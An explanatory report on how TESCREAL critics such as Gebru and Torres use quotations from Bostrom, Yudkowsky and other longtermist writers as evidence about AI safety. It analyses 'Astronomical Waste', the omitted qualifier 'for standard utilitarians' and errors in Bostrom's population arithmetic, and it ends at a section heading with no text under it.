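# Quoting the Cosmic Passages: How TESCREAL Critics Use Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Longtermist Writings as Evidence about AI Safety

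## The dispute and the argument the critics make from quotations

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the acronym in 2023. They treat the seven movements as one bundle of ideologies that share the hope that humanity or its successors will settle space and number in the trillions. They argue that this hope drives the race to build superhuman AI and much of the work to make it safe.

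Much of the critics' evidence consists of quotations. In the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom as holding that "priority number one, two, three, and four should … be to reduce existential risk". Torres took this to mean that all other causes are "smaller fish not worth frying". This leaves open whether Bostrom meant that and, if he did, whether a line from a philosophy journal explains why people work on AI safety, since many of them might simply be afraid of dying. Defenders of the field answer that critics have taken such lines out of context or picked lines that few people in the field would endorse.

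### People and terms

Gebru researches algorithmic bias. She lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres, who published as Phil Torres until about 2021, writes on the history of ideas about human extinction and spent years in the movement they now criticize. In July 2023, at a live event that Truthdig transcribed as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said they left because they had begun to read scholars who were not white men, had found the philosophical arguments weaker than one might hope, and had studied utopian movements that turned violent.

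Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 article. In 2005 he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who works outside academia, started the website LessWrong in 2009. He is the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone on Earth if companies built it under anything like present conditions.

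Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. AI safety is the work of keeping such systems from doing harm. Alignment, a part of that work, is the attempt to give them the goals their makers intend.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition doesn't mention Homo sapiens, which matters because many of these writers expect posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond ours that descend from humans or that humans make. Torres therefore distinguishes terminal extinction, the end of Homo sapiens, from final extinction, the end of Homo sapiens with no successors. If posthumans replaced us, that would be terminal but not final extinction.

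These authors use "potential" to include the cosmic endowment, which is the matter and energy in space that a civilization starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. Estimates of how many people it could support are highest when they include digital people, conscious minds that run as computer programs. In this report, a cosmic passage is any passage that relies on space settlement, vast future populations or posthuman successors.

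According to longtermism, making the far future go better is among our most important moral tasks; strong versions make it the overriding one. Torres does not object to long-term thinking itself. In Current Affairs, they wrote that people ought to care about others equally no matter when those others live, but objected to the further idea that we have a duty to fill the universe with as much value as possible.

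Longtermists use expected value to set priorities based on how many people could live in the future. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Torres takes an example from the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Suppose that 10^14 people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction, and that some project lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million. Then 10^14 × 10^-8 = 10^6, so the project is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres asks the reader to picture two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that lowers the risk of extinction by this tiny amount, and points out that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin to choose between them.

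The calculation gives that result only if a life that never begins counts as a loss. Total utilitarians think it does, because they want to maximize the sum of wellbeing and adding happy lives increases it. On a person-affecting view, our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and a life never created is not a loss. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the same project saves 80 lives in expectation. The total view's figure is 12,500 times larger, and most of the quoted passages assume that view or argue from it.

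Scale is important in longtermists' own arguments, not only in critics' accounts of them. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a technical paper on how to value large populations, lists the recent defenses of longtermism, including those of Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill, and Toby Ord. It observes that all of them appeal in some way to the astronomical size of the far future.

### How the critique developed, 2021 to 2026

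Torres began with a self-published short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, whose title borrows a phrase from Bostrom. Haydn Belfield, writing from inside the field, gave an early answer in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. He conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that they don't apply to newer statements of longtermism, above all Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Torres's Current Affairs essay appeared in July 2021, and a longer one followed in the magazine Aeon that October. Neither essay used the word TESCREAL. Both criticized longtermism, and their main example of its harm was complacency about climate change.

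Torres and Gebru came up with the acronym TESCREAL while drafting a paper on the ideas behind AGI, because every time they named someone they had to list the movements that person belonged to. In June 2023 Torres explained the acronym to a general audience in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres calls transhumanism, the wish to re-engineer the human species with technology, the "backbone" of the bundle. Extropianism was its first organized form, around 1990. Singularitarians expect an explosion of machine intelligence, and modern cosmists, who follow the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, look forward to re-engineering space and time. Rationalists, the community around LessWrong, try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do the most good, often by calculation. Torres calls longtermism the "galaxy brain" because it joins the other themes into one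 account of what the future should be.

The term "TESCREAL" spread before the paper did. In December 2023, *Views on AI aren't binary*, a survey of disagreements between AI-ethics and alignment researchers, reported that some on the ethics side used the TESCREAL bundle to challenge the moral and intellectual legitimacy of the whole alignment agenda.

First Monday, an online journal of internet research, published the paper itself in April 2024 under the title "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes three kinds of evidence in it. Gebru and Torres analyzed primary texts by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, drew on investigative reporting about projects and financial ties, and used secondary literature on the history of eugenics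 and transhumanism. From this they derived four properties that the seven movements share:

- a common ancestry that goes back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, together with overlapping membership today
- an eschatology, or doctrine of last things, that promises either utopia or apocalypse
- discriminatory attitudes, which they find in the preoccupation with IQ among other places
- influence, much of it through billionaires who have given or spent tens of billions of dollars

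The cosmic passages are mainly evidence for the eschatology. The other properties need different evidence, so a reader who rejected every line about space settlement would still have to answer most of the paper's argument.

The paper is mainly about why people build AGI, and it raises safety as part of its criticism. As Jaiswal reports, Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI is unsafe from the start because nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. They also argue that talk of existential risk lets companies pose as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for present harm. They recommend building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

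That emphasis fits what Gebru has said about her own work. At the Truthdig event she said she was mainly interested in how eugenic thought shapes both the wish to create AGI and the picture of what it will do, so it is inaccurate to treat her as mainly a critic of Bostrom's population estimates. Torres distinguished two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to change a population over generations by controlling who had children. Second-wave eugenicists hope to alter individuals directly. Torres dates this wave from the genetic engineering of the 1970s and counts transhumanism as part of it. The eugenics argument draws on different quotations from the cosmic ones, including a passage in a list of existential risks where Bostrom worries that people with less intellectual talent might outbreed those with more. Whether these quotations support the critics' case is a separate question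 from whether the cosmic ones do.

Others have reached similar conclusions by different arguments. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary criticized longtermism's ethical theory rather than its futurism, and traced the problem to its commitment to consequentialism, the view that right action is whatever produces the best outcome. Wikipedia's article *TESCREAL* lists several more critics, including the novelist Charles Stross, who argued that talk of existential risk lets billionaires pursue projects out of science fiction, and the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who argued that a focus on distant goals can excuse racial inequity and environmental damage now. In 2025 the science writer Adam Becker published a book on the subject, *More Everything Forever*.

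Torres has since restated the thesis in the reference entry *TESCREAL*, writing that the AGI race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". *Whose Safety?*, a paper published in November 2026, traces the roots of AI safety to the bundle and contends, following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, that the humanity the bundle promises to liberate does not include Black and marginalized people.

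### The argument, step by step

No single text sets out the critics' whole argument from quotation to motive. The version below combines the essays, the live event and the First Monday paper, and is as strong as those sources allow.

1. The founding authors describe a goal of cosmic size. They picture posthuman or digital people spread through the reachable universe, and Bostrom puts the possible number at 10^58 or more.
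2. They define the worst outcome as the loss of that future. On this view, Torres writes in Truthdig, the greatest tragedy of an AI apocalypse would lie less in 8 billion deaths than in the "nonbirth" of trillions of people who would otherwise have lived.
3. They use expected value to compare that loss with present needs, and the present loses. The 1.3 billion people who live in multidimensional poverty are a tiny number beside 10^58.
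4. They regard superintelligence as the hinge. If people build it well, it brings the cosmic future and removes most other dangers on the way; if they build it badly, that future is gone. Hence AI safety comes first. Greaves and MacAskill, as Current Affairs reports them, equate every $100 spent on safe superintelligence with a trillion lives saved, on the assumption that 10^24 further people could exist.
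5. People who hold these ideas built the field. Torres credits longtermists with pioneering AI safety. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found two of the main organizations concerned with existential risk, and Gebru observes that members of the various movements attend the same conferences.
6. People who hold these ideas also paid for it, and for the companies. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI with Peter Thiel and others. Gebru said in 2023 that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from billionaires in the bundle, most of it from the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. The reading list on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds a gift of $665 million from one cryptocurrency magnate to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for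 strict rules on AI.
7. The cosmic hope is therefore the best explanation of what the field does. It accounts for the attention to extinction, for the neglect of people whom AI already harms, and for the odd fact that some who warn of an AI apocalypse have also founded AI companies.

The critics use quotations to support their claims about the goal, the worst outcome and the arithmetic. Quotations also provide most of the support for their claim about superintelligence, though the history of the field supports it too. Their claims about who built and paid for the field rest on evidence about institutions, shared membership and money, so correcting a Bostrom quotation would not affect them. The critics infer their conclusion from both kinds of evidence, neither of which directly records a motive.

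In Current Affairs, Torres uses the writings of Bostrom and Ord to explain a remark by Tallinn, who told CNBC in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", a self-amplifying rise in temperature. Torres first considers a cynical explanation, that a man worth an estimated $900 million is playing down a danger that will hardly affect him. They then argue that longtermism is the deeper explanation. Bostrom, whose institute Tallinn funded, had classed moderate warming as "endurable", and Ord had put the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. This is a reasonable hypothesis about Tallinn, who moves in these circles and uses their vocabulary, but extending it to thousands of researchers would require evidence about those researchers.

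The best argument for the wider inference is that it helps explain the dispute between Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development, while Andreessen calls it a moral obligation. Torres argues that the two share a picture of the future and differ over the odds of disaster. Andreessen for a time had the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. If both camps do share one vision, a critic who studies it has found something that the participants tend to overlook while arguing with each other.

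Gebru and Torres also limit their claim in ways their opponents do not always notice. According to Jaiswal, they grant in the First Monday paper that not everyone working toward AGI subscribes to these worldviews, because their thesis is about what drives the race to build AGI as a whole. In Truthdig, Torres says Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive" and calls the TESCREAL bundle the other part of the picture. Their claim is therefore consistent with some safety researchers never having thought about the cosmic endowment, but not with a field full of such researchers.

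The argument has two weaknesses that a reader can see without checking the originals. First, Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", and a link may be a belief, a friendship or a grant. The looser the link, the less a quotation from one member can reveal about another. Second, the critics move between two accounts of what the ideas do. In the chain above, cosmic hopes move people to act. But the subtitle of the Current Affairs essay describes longtermism as justifying "the social preferences of elites", and Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the doctrine suits billionaires because nobody tells them to give their money away to people alive now. In this second account, the hopes are an excuse for what the rich would have done anyway. Both accounts can be true of different people, or even of the same person. A published passage is fairly good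 evidence that an excuse is available, but weaker evidence that anyone acts on it.

### The most quoted passages

Most of the disputed lines come from five works by Bostrom: the articles "Existential Risks" (2002), "Astronomical Waste" (2003), "The Future of Humanity" (2009) and "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Critics also repeatedly quote Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation on the far future, Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (circulated in 2019, revised in 2021), and Yudkowsky's 2023 reply to someone who asked how many people may die to prevent AGI. Beckstead later oversaw grants to Bostrom's institute.

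| Passage, in brief | Source and year | Where Torres quotes it | What it is said to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| History's worst disasters are "mere ripples" | Bostrom, "Existential Risks", 2002 | Current Affairs; Truthdig event | The cosmic view trivializes atrocities |
| Reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three, and four" | Bostrom, "Astronomical Waste", 2003 | Current Affairs | No other cause is worth much effort |
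| The breakdown of civilization would be "a small misstep for mankind" | Bostrom, "The Future of Humanity", 2009 | Current Affairs | Climate deaths matter little if humanity's potential survives |
| Donors should not "fritter" resources on "feel-good projects" | Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention", 2013 | Current Affairs | Aid to the global poor is a waste |
| A minute cut in existential risk outweighs a billion lives | Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention", 2013 | Current Affairs | Sacrificing living people could be right |
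| The future could hold 10^58 digital people | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Current Affairs; Truthdig essay | The unborn outnumber, and so outrank, the living |
| Saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" | Beckstead, dissertation, 2013 | Current Affairs | Longtermism favors the rich and supports white supremacy |
| Short-run effects are little more than "tie-breakers" | Greaves and MacAskill, 2019 | Current Affairs | Present suffering barely counts |
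| With enough survivors there is "a chance of reaching the stars" | Yudkowsky, online reply, 2023 | Truthdig essay | Mass death is an acceptable price for a cosmic future |

Torres quotes all nine passages, and six of them are Bostrom's. Only the last is about AI policy. The estimate of 10^58 comes from a book about AI, but the other seven come from general works on ethics and the future, so a critic who wants to use them against AI safety has to explain how they relate to it.

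Some of these lines have also troubled readers who aren't hostile to effective altruism. Current Affairs cites the philosopher Peter Singer, an inspiration to the movement, who in 2015 called the remark about feel-good projects "harsh language". It also cites the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who worried about what a political leader persuaded by Bostrom's arithmetic might do.

### Four questions to ask of a passage

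Defenders reply to the critics in several ways, which do not all address the same point. Some complain of selective quotation. They say the critic copies the words accurately but leaves out context that changes what they assert, or who asserts them. This complaint is about what a passage says, so a reader can settle it by checking the original. It can be right about one passage and wrong about another, so one misleading quotation does not refute the critic's whole argument.

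A quoted passage does not always state a view its author endorses. Philosophers often work out what a theory implies without accepting it, sometimes in order to discredit it. Ozy Brennan makes this defense in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), and argues that Torres's case that the bundle is dangerous centers on its members' fondness for wild thought experiments. The defense works when an author explored a conclusion without endorsing it, but not when the author recommended it.

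Even if the author did endorse the passage, the case for worrying about AI may not need it. Ord estimates the risk at 1 in 10. If we assume for simplicity that the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected toll among the 8 billion people alive today is 800 million deaths. That would justify alarm even on a person-affecting view, which leaves out people who might never exist. At a risk of one in a hundred million, the expected toll among the living falls to 80, and only the trillions of people who might be born later could make the matter urgent. How much the argument depends on future people therefore varies with how likely one thinks the disaster is, and people in the field disagree about that by orders of magnitude.

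The last question is whether the passage motivates anyone who works on AI safety. A sentence may be accurately quoted, sincerely meant and unnecessary to the argument, yet still have drawn someone into the field at nineteen. It may also be the premise of a famous paper that few people now working in the field have read. Wikipedia records a complaint by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that he has never met a cosmist and yet learns that he is in league with them. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it is relevant to this question. To answer his complaint, critics would need evidence of what people in the field believe, what reasons they give, and how they spend their money when concern for people alive today and hope for a cosmic future would lead to different choices.

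## Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and the missing words "for standard utilitarians"

The line about "priority number one, two, three, and four" comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a seven-page article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. In it, Bostrom asked what utilitarians should do about the fact that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. His sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", which Torres left out. How much the omission matters depends on the surrounding argument, which Bostrom sets out in four short parts.

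### How many lives a delay costs

In part I, Bostrom tries to measure what humanity loses for each century it fails to settle space. He first mentions Milan Ćirković's estimate of at least 10^46 potential lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases. Bostrom sets this figure aside because it assumes that people could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

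His own estimate counts computing power instead, on the assumption that the future people would be digital. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilization might build a planet-sized computer around each star and get 10^42 operations per second from it. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a convincing environment would add little to this. The calculation is then short:

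- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second = 10^55 operations per second
- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 per brain = 10^38 minds running at the same time

If each life lasts about a century, about 10^38 lives are lost for every century of delay. A century has roughly 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

He also gives a version for readers who doubt that a computer program could be a person. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10^13 lives. That is 10^15 times smaller than the digital figure. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter so long as they are huge, and he later published larger ones.

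### Why safety outweighs speed

Part II seems to imply that humanity should hurry. Bringing space settlement forward by one second would add 10^29 lives, or 10^13 on the biological estimate, and Bostrom remarks that few other philanthropic causes could match this. A reader who stopped here would think the article was a manifesto for faster technology.

In part III Bostrom rejects that conclusion. Humanity might settle space late, but it might also never do so, because an existential catastrophe could come first. He claims that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the working, but we can reconstruct it. Suppose that a spacefaring civilization would produce value at a steady rate for T years, and that its chance of coming about is P. A delay of d years removes a fraction d/T of the value, so its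 expected cost is P × d/T. Lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 to P. The gain and the cost are equal when

d = 0.01 × T/P.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and P is 1, a gain of one percentage point in safety would justify a delay of 10 million years. The justified delay is longer if the civilization lasts longer or its chance of success is lower. Even a gain of one millionth of a percentage point would justify a delay of ten years. Bostrom thinks people could realistically change the date of space settlement only by years or decades, so almost any real gain in safety would justify the wait.

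The number of future people cancels out of this formula because it multiplies the loss from delay and the benefit of safety equally. A utilitarian who expected a million people at a time, for a billion years, would get the same answer as one who expected 10^38. The huge populations matter only when someone compares existential risk with a cause whose benefits lie outside the cosmic future, such as reducing poverty.

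Torres makes that comparison in Current Affairs, weighing a billion living people in extreme poverty against a tiny fraction of Bostrom's 10^23 biological humans. Bostrom does not discuss such a choice in "Astronomical Waste", but he writes in its abstract that standard utilitarians ought to focus "all their efforts" on ensuring that colonization eventually happens. Torres's description of everything else as "smaller fish" is accurate for that group.

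### What Torres cut

Torres quotes the line as "priority number one, two, three, and four should … be to reduce existential risk", leaving out the opening phrase "for standard utilitarians" and replacing "consequently" with an ellipsis. These cuts make Bostrom appear to be telling everyone what to do, when he is telling utilitarians what follows from their theory.

Torres introduced the line in slightly different ways. In Current Affairs they attributed it to "Bostrom's longtermist framework". Their Aeon essay, *Against longtermism*, introduced it with "As Bostrom wrote in 2003" and added that Bostrom "reiterated this several years later" in his remark about feel-good projects. A reader of the Aeon essay would take the line as a conviction Bostrom held and repeated.

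Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in a 2021 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that the omitted phrase was a crucial qualifier. Balwit argued that Bostrom was exploring the implications of one ethical view, not endorsing it, and cited three of his papers as evidence that he was not even a consequentialist. Balwit also noted that he was among the first people in the field to warn against relying on expected value alone. Balwit added that Torres had treated academic philosophy as policy advice and had cut other passages in misleading ways.

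Most of Balwit's essay is about what longtermists want. Balwit argued that by humanity's "potential" they mean above all the people who could one day live, and that this does not commit anyone to digital minds or settling space. Some longtermists would be content with humanity living peacefully on Earth for a billion years. Longtermists also don't have to be utilitarians, and Balwit is not one.

Balwit also distinguished where the next dollar would do the most good from how society should divide all its money. Longtermist causes were then receiving about $200 million a year, while philanthropists alone gave $5 billion to $9 billion to climate work. A person could therefore put existential risk first for their own donation and still want governments to spend far more on the climate. The distinction is a sensible way to understand a priority, although Bostrom did not draw it in 2003.

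### Torres's answer

Torres replied on LessWrong with "A Harmful Idea", which reprints Balwit's essay with comments between the paragraphs and stops about halfway through. Torres first pointed out that Balwit was defending her own boss. That is a good reason to check what Balwit wrote, but it doesn't affect whether a quotation is missing three words.

Torres answered the charge about the missing qualifier by saying that their target was the view Bostrom had set out, regardless of who believed it. They noted that Peter Singer also writes of the view as Bostrom's. Torres's answer fairly describes their Current Affairs essay, which refers to a framework, but not their Aeon essay, which says that Bostrom "reiterated" the point. The missing words, "for standard utilitarians", also named the view that Torres said they were targeting.

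Torres had a better reply about utilitarianism itself. They argued that total utilitarianism is integral to this kind of longtermism and largely motivates the argument from astronomical waste, and that the Aeon essay goes on to show this. They quoted the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who told an effective altruism conference that the simplest argument for the long-term future is available to a hedonistic total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of pleasure over pain. Torres added that a contractualist, who asks what principles people could justify to one another, has little basis for longtermism, because people who never exist can have no complaint. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary similarly argues that longtermists often insist they are uncertain which moral theory is right, yet still lean toward consequentialism. If Torres and Crary are correct, the qualifier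 "for standard utilitarians" describes much of the movement. But Torres would have to support that claim about longtermists with evidence, and could have done so while quoting Bostrom's sentence in full.

Torres replied that they could not find anywhere in the papers Balwit cited where Bostrom denies being a consequentialist, and that a person can be one while denying it. Neither writer quotes a passage that would settle whether he is one. The question also matters less than both writers suggest, because Bostrom did not limit his argument to people who share any one moral theory.

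On the charge of treating philosophy as policy advice, Torres answered that the study of existential risk openly aims to change the world and that its ideas have reached very powerful people, including Elon Musk. This is as good a reason to quote the article accurately as it is to take it seriously, because magazine readers who see the line are unlikely to look up the original.

### How far Bostrom's argument reaches

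Bostrom included the qualifier deliberately. He names utilitarians in the title of part III and writes "standard utilitarians" twice in the abstract. So Balwit was right that Torres changed the sentence's meaning by removing a condition.

Balwit nonetheless makes the article sound more detached than it is. In part II Bostrom writes, in his own voice, that utilitarians "are not the only ones who should strongly oppose astronomical waste". His argument applies to any theory of value that does not discount a person's welfare because many other happy people exist or because that welfare comes later. Such a theory can value friendship, beauty and noble character as well as pleasure. Bostrom adds that even someone who discounts the future a little, or who thinks extra people add less value once there are many, could reach a similar conclusion. In the abstract he writes that some ethical views combining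 utilitarian considerations with other criteria "will also be committed to a similar bottom line".

Torres could have quoted these passages against Balwit, though they don't quite replace the missing words. Part II is about what has value, and people can agree that empty galaxies are an enormous loss while disagreeing about what anyone must do about it. Someone might believe that we owe more to people who are already here, or that we may not use certain means however good the end. Bostrom allows for this at the end of part IV. He writes that mixed views "might or might not" lead to the same conclusions, depending on what one adds to the utilitarian part, which is a weaker claim than the abstract makes. He concludes that existential risk should fill the first four places on a list of priorities, but only for standard utilitarians.

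Nothing in the article settles whether Bostrom believed this himself. Eleven years later, he ended *Superintelligence* by presenting the reduction of existential risk as "our principal moral priority", at least from a secular perspective that is also impersonal, meaning that it counts everyone who might ever live. In a 2026 online discussion of his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that "Astronomical Waste" and two of his other papers had focused mostly on what follows from an impersonal perspective. He added that working out a theory's implications is standard practice in philosophy, and that people who hate longtermism had attacked him for doing so. This supports Balwit's reading, though Bostrom was describing his own work more than twenty years later.

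The mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't think that such framing excuses an author. Bostrom states in the new working paper that he considers only the interests of people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström called this "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as just the result of a calculation. He insisted that Bostrom take responsibility for what he chooses to study and publish. Yet he also names Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, and lists "Astronomical Waste" among the works that helped found longtermism. His objection could apply to the 2003 article too, and restoring the qualifier would not weaken it as it weakens Torres's quotation.

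### The view from people now alive

Critics seldom quote part IV, in which Bostrom drops the total view. He considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, for whom extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who exist. He supposes that a sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years of life in total. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would then be worth as much as giving 60 million people another 40 years each.

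Bostrom puts this loss "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. He writes that someone who took this view should regard existential risk as very important but "not completely dominating". They would have no easy answer about where to direct their efforts, since that would depend on which kind of philanthropy they were best placed to help. Readers who knew Bostrom only from the priority line would not expect this passage.

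Bostrom then argues that the result changes if some people now alive might live long enough to share in the settlement of space, perhaps because a technological "singularity" occurs in their lifetime or because medicine learns to reverse aging. He argues that technological forecasts have been too unreliable for anyone to confidently put the chance below about 1 percent. Those people might use the resources of the stars to extend their lives and expand their minds. A 1 percent chance of living for a billion years is worth 10 million years in expectation, which is 250,000 times the 40 years they would otherwise lose to extinction.

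That calculation works only if the billionth year is worth as much as the first, and Bostrom grants that this is not obvious. Today people gain less and less from extra resources once their basic needs are met, and he observes that even Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. He suspects that technology could change this by giving people new ways to turn resources into wellbeing.

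If he is right, avoiding extinction becomes far more important to people now alive, but so does avoiding death from old age before the technology arrives. If everyone now living dies and later generations settle space, a total utilitarian loses little, but someone with a person-affecting view loses everything that matters to them. Bostrom concludes that the total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, while someone with the person-affecting view should weigh the two and put more emphasis on speed.

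He developed this idea further in 2026. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, again assumed that people have 40 years left on average. He supposed that a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the system at once carries a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

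(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same reasoning would allow a risk of at most one in three.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay in which safety research makes the system less dangerous, the best delay is usually a few years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, or if people care less about years far in the future. He states that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, and in the online discussion he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one.

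These results do not fit the critics' contrast between people who care about the cosmic future and people who care about the living. Bostrom's arithmetic favors waiting for the sake of the cosmic future but hurrying for the sake of people alive now. Torres could fairly answer that Bostrom's hopes for the living are transhumanist too, since they depend on abolishing old age. But the 2026 model requires neither space settlement nor trillions of descendants, so someone could want to build superintelligence soon without being motivated by either.

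### What the article can show about AI safety

"Astronomical Waste" contains almost nothing about AI. The word "superintelligence" appears only in the title of an earlier article that Bostrom cites for the brain's processing power. He mentions the singularity in part IV as one way present people might live to see space settled. Bostrom does not list possible causes of an existential catastrophe or consider whether machines could be one. He refers to his 2002 article for the idea of existential risk.

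To get from the priority line to AI safety, a person would also have to believe that AI accounts for a large share of existential risk and that people can do something useful about it. Neither belief is in the article. A standard utilitarian who was more afraid of engineered diseases could accept Bostrom's whole argument and work on vaccines. Someone else could hold both beliefs about AI, care nothing about space colonization, and work on AI safety to protect people alive today.

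The article is also poor evidence that cosmic hopes drive companies to build AI quickly. By the reasoning in part III, a ban on superintelligence that delayed space settlement by a thousand years would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, leaving aside other dangers that might arise during the delay. A utilitarian who accepted this reasoning would be more likely to campaign for a ban than to found an AI company, unless they believed their company would make the world safer.

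## The estimates of 10^52 and 10^58 future lives

Bostrom published larger population estimates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the article, he compares a tiny reduction in existential risk with saving a billion lives. In the book, he estimates that the stars could support at least 10^58 digital lives. Torres quotes both works to argue that longtermists would give up living people for the sake of future ones who may never exist.

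### From one planet to the reachable universe

In the article, Bostrom tries to work out how much humanity would lose in an existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. Bostrom then estimates the size of the lost future on three sets of assumptions:

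- On Earth alone, a billion people could live sustainably for a billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.
- Biological humans in the reachable universe could live 10^34 years between them, or 10^32 lives. Bostrom assumes one habitable planet for every thousand stars, with a billion people on it for a billion years.
- Digital people could live 10^54 subjective years (years as the person experiences them), or 10^52 lives.

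Bostrom gives the inputs for the digital estimate in his endnotes. His figures for the size and density of the reachable universe imply about 3 × 10^19 stars. He keeps the computing power of a star and of a brain from "Astronomical Waste" and adds that stars last 5 billion years on average. The calculation is then:

- 3 × 10^19 stars × 10^42 operations per second ÷ 10^17 per brain = 3 × 10^44 minds at a time
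- 3 × 10^44 minds × 5 × 10^9 years = 1.5 × 10^54 years of life

Bostrom also converts the 10^54 years into 10^71 computer operations, but the right figure is about 10^78. He seems to have multiplied operations per second by years without converting the years to seconds. This error doesn't change the number of lives, but he made another mistake in the sentence that critics quote.

### A gap of ten billion

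In that sentence, Bostrom gives the estimate of 10^52 lives only a 1% chance of being correct. He then considers reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". He concludes that this would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20 lives. His own inputs give a different answer:

- 1% of 10^52 lives = 10^50 lives
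- one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point = 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20
- 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

So Bostrom understated the result by a factor of ten billion. Readers who have redone the calculation also got 10^30 and could explain the gap only as a mistake. The old British billion, which is a million million, doesn't explain it, because the inputs then give 10^24 lives and his conclusion 10^26. The corrected figure makes his comparison more extreme.

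Torres repeated the conclusion without noticing the error and added a smaller one. In Current Affairs they wrote that Bostrom supposed a 1% chance of 10^54 "conscious beings", but 10^54 is his number of life-years, and the number of lives is a hundred times smaller. *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Sirius, 2023) quotes Torres later using the right unit, "10^52 digital lifetimes". The mix-up didn't affect Torres's argument, because they took the figure of a hundred billion times a billion lives directly from Bostrom.

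### The cosmic endowment box in *Superintelligence*

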